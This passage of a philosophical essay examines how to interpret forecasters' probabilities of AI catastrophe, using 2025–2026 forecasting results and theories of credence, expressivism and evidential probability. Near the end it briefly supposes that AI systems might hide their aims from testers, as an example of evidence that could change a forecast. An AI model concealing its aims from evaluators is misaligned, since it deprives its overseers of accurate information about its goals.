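Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a second set of forecasts, from 421 participants, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating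 of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how soon human-level AI will come, because one considers the scores weaker evidence about its arrival.

Progress in 2026 has again been faster than many forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

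In August, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 contest, scored ten of her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her score can't show whether she is right about that, because it depends on how closely those predictions are related to the larger question.

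### Fit with the evidence

If a forecast is correct when it fits the evidence, Ben could be right to say 8% even if catastrophe comes, and Ana could be right to say 60% if she has different evidence. To avoid this result, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, develop a version of what Yalcin called content probabilism. They hold that credences are beliefs about probability, so the 60% is part of what Ana believes.

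People who call AI doom likely or unlikely mean evidential probability, not objective chance. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a second toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. After the first toss, the objective chance of heads on the second is 0 or 1. But for someone who hasn't seen the first toss, the evidential probability of heads is one half, and saying so does more than report how confident anyone feels.

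Their main innovation is to borrow MacFarlane's relativism, so that each person should assess claims about probability, including other people's, by the total evidence that person has now. Ana's belief is still not *about* evidence. Similarly, two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon without having heard of time zones, even though time zones determine which of them is right.

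One of Buchanan and Dogramaci's arguments for putting degrees of probability into the content of belief is that telling doesn't come in degrees. If a friend tells us that rain is likely, and we trust her, we can say "I believe what you said." They think Bayesians cannot make sense of this, since on the Bayesian view the only thing to believe is that it will rain, and she didn't say that. An expressivist can answer that believing what she said is having the high credence she expressed, as in Yalcin's clause for "believe".

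Their argument from coherence is stronger. It is irrational to have a higher credence in rain than in rain or snow. If credences are beliefs about probability, this is because the two beliefs can't both be true. Bayesians have to appeal to accuracy or bets to explain it.

On this view, if Ana and Ben have shared all their evidence, at most one of them is right, because Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that one body of evidence never gives the same proposition two probabilities. They allow that it may give no precise probability, for instance to rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. AI catastrophe is surely at least as hard a case.

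If Ana and Ben haven't shared their evidence, each may correctly call their own claim true and the other's false. On this theory, Ben also can't turn out to have been right if the catastrophe happened. Anyone who survives and knows the outcome has evidence that makes the probability 1, so they should call "Catastrophe is likely" true and both "60%" and "8%" false. Those forecasts may still have been reasonable at the time, so whether a forecast was reasonable has to be a separate question from whether it was true.

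### Evidence that nobody can read

The inscrutable evidence argument is aimed at any view on which credences are beliefs about evidential probability. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* gives a version with Amy and her package. Amy knows that the package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number is 2 multiplied by itself 82,589,933 times, minus 1. She knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which. Her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. Yet she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, because she knows that her evidence settles the matter, and that the probability is therefore 0 or 1. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn, so the number ends in 1 and the package has arrived.)

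Similarly, Ana might think that the technical literature either strongly supports or strongly undermines the claim that AI is dangerous, but be unable to follow the arguments. She could settle on a probability of 0.60 without believing that the literature supports that number.

Buchanan and Dogramaci reply with the case of a meteorologist who knows that the data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that disrupts the ability to interpret data. They say the meteorologist's total evidence includes the fact about the drug, so one half may be the right probability after all. This reply works well for Ana, whose evidence includes the fact that she can't follow the arguments. It works less well for Amy, because her evidence logically implies the last digit, and adding facts about her laziness doesn't change that. If evidential probabilities obey the probability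 calculus, whatever the evidence implies has a probability of 1. If they don't, we lose the neat explanation of why credences should be coherent.

Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. People often accept things they think are false because it helps them decide. Someone working out where a water balloon will land may accept Newton's laws while believing Einstein's. Zelda, who keeps calculating the correct tip as either $45 or $55, runs out of time and settles on $50, which she knows is wrong. Amy likewise accepts 50% to decide whether to ask a neighbour to fetch the package.

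Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is a credence. If it is not, Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only acts as if she had one, and the same may be true of many people who give a p(doom). If it is, some credences involve no commitment to truth. In that case, Ana could accept 60% and Ben 8% as working figures without either believing that the evidence supports their own figure, and they would not have the factual dispute that the theory was supposed to provide. The reply saves the theory from the counterexample but makes it much less relevant to disagreements about AI doom.

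Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, objects to the view that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. Evidence should guide credence, Schwarz argues, but this is a norm and not part of what "credence" means. We can imagine someone who bets heavily on an event and says she is confident of it, while judging that all the relevant evidence makes it improbable. She may be irrational, but we understand the description, which we wouldn't if her credence were simply a belief about evidential probability.

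Schwarz suggests a repair on which "the probability of catastrophe is 60%" is true relative to a probability function if that function gives catastrophe 0.60, whether or not the function fits any evidence. This is close to Yalcin's clause. But then believing that the probability is 60% isn't believing that the world is one way rather than another, and perhaps we can only explain what it is by talking about credences. The repaired theory no longer reduces credence to belief, and it leaves Ana and Ben with no fact to disagree about.

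### "That's true"

Expressivists can also say that Ana's claim is true if they adopt a deflationary theory of truth, on which calling a claim true only endorses it. "It's true that catastrophe is likely" then expresses the same high credence as "Catastrophe is likely". Moss gives an answer of this kind, on which the belief that rain is likely is true if and only if rain is likely.

This lets people call claims true in the ordinary way. Someone can say that everything Ana told the committee was true without repeating what she said, and nobody can coherently call both Ana's and Ben's claims true. But it doesn't provide a neutral standard for choosing between them. Ana will call her claim true, Ben will call his true, and a third person will have to decide how likely catastrophe is before agreeing with either.

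If expressivists use "fact" in as thin a sense as "true", they can even say it is a fact that catastrophe is likely. They then need to restate their denial that probability claims state facts. Their difference from descriptivists has to lie in how they explain Ana's state of mind, which they take to be a high credence in catastrophe rather than a belief in some further fact.

### "But I might be mistaken"

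Admitting that you could be wrong seems to require something to be wrong about. Expressivists in ethics face this problem with remarks such as "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken." Simon Blackburn answers that the speaker doubts whether her attitude would survive if she were better informed, more imaginative and so on. Andy Egan objects that she could also sensibly say, "Even if my belief survived all that, it might be mistaken." On Blackburn's analysis, she would be saying that even if her belief survived, it might not survive.

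Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, uses credal expressivism instead. On this view, "I might be mistaken" expresses some credence that eating meat is not wrong. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong can say this coherently, because people can believe something without being certain of it. The remark also still makes sense after "Even if my belief survived". It is harder to explain what a credence in a moral claim is. Beddor suggests that a person's credence that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which they plan to blame people who eat it.

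The same account does not work for "I believe catastrophe is probable, but I might be mistaken." The second half could express a credence that there will be no catastrophe. Ana has such a credence, 0.40, but it is not an admission of error, since she said "probable" because she thought catastrophe might not happen. The second half could instead express a credence that catastrophe is *not probable*, but on Yalcin's theory she can't have one. Charlow's argument about "might" applies here too: "Catastrophe is probable" is true at all her open worlds, so her credence in it is 1. Beddor notes that "I'm rationally certain that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken" sounds odd. On Yalcin's theory, Ana's remark should sound just as odd, but it is perfectly ordinary.

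Representing Ana's beliefs as a set of probability functions doesn't help. If some function in the set assigns catastrophe a probability of one half or less, she doesn't accept "Catastrophe is probable" in the first place.

Moss's theory does better. Ana thinks catastrophe would be likely if AI came early (0.80) but not if it came later (0.30), and her credence that it will come later is 0.40. So, relative to the question of timing, she can say that catastrophe might not be probable. Ben can't say, relative to timing, that catastrophe might be probable, since he would call it unlikely either way (0.20 or 0.05). He would need another question, such as whether AI systems hide their aims from testers. The theory therefore captures the thought that new information might change one's mind. But if Ana learned in 2030 that AI was arriving late, she needn't conclude that she had been mistaken in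 2026.

On Charlow's own theory, people can have credences in probability claims themselves, so Beddor's account applies directly. Ana might be 80% confident that catastrophe is probable and 20% confident that it isn't. The expressivist then has to explain what her 20% credence is, just as Beddor has to explain moral credences.

Blackburn's idea may suit probability better than ethics if we imagine Ana with the same evidence but more time and care, rather than with full information, which would take her credence to 1 or 0. "I might be mistaken" is then an ordinary claim about her own thinking. It means that she might have weighed the evidence badly, for example by multiplying wrongly or giving one alarming test too much weight. Egan's objection returns only if she adds, "Even if I have weighed this evidence perfectly, catastrophe might not be probable on it." A descriptivist who believes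 in evidential probability can make sense of that remark if weighing evidence perfectly doesn't guarantee the right answer. An expressivist will probably say that she has nothing left to worry about, and ordinary speakers might agree.

### Expressivism about chance

Some philosophers extend expressivism to objective chance, such as a coin's bias or the half-life of radium. *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) develops Bruno de Finetti's idea that judgments about chance express symmetries in a person's credences about outcomes.

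The symmetry is exchangeability: the credence in a sequence of tosses depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that anyone with such credences, over sequences of any length, has the same credences as a person who thinks the tosses are independent, each with a fixed chance of heads, and is unsure what that chance is. For example, suppose someone's credences in two tosses are:

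| Sequence | Credence |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.34 |
| Heads, tails | 0.16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.34 |

A person who thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2 has a credence of 0.50 in heads on each toss and 0.34 in heads on both of two tosses, since 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. If the first toss lands heads, their credence in heads on the second rises from 0.50 to 0.34 ÷ 0.50 = 0.68. The person seems to be learning about the coin's bias, but we can describe the whole change in terms of credences about tosses.

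Schwarz then adds chances to the model as an extra parameter. Credences cover pairs of a world and a chance hypothesis, and the credences about outcomes determine the rest. This lets people be unsure or wrong about a chance, and the chance doesn't depend on what they think. In this model, a rational person will reject "If our beliefs about chance were different, the chances would be different." One worry is that two scientists whose credences have different symmetries could put the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and 42 years, and neither would be objectively wrong. Schwarz answers that we can count some starting credences as irrational.

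So an expressivist about chance can explain "I might be mistaken" more easily than an expressivist about "likely". If Ana divided her credence equally between a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance, her overall credence would be 0.60, and she could say that the chance is perhaps high and perhaps low. But "likely" doesn't always concern chance, as Swanson's raffle example shows. De Finetti's approach is also easier to apply to coins, because a person can treat one toss like another, and it is much less clear which past cases resemble an AI catastrophe. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 project compared the arrival of powerful AI with the arrival of humans, while someone else might compare it with electricity. On this approach, people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may be disagreeing about which past cases to treat as the same kind of event.
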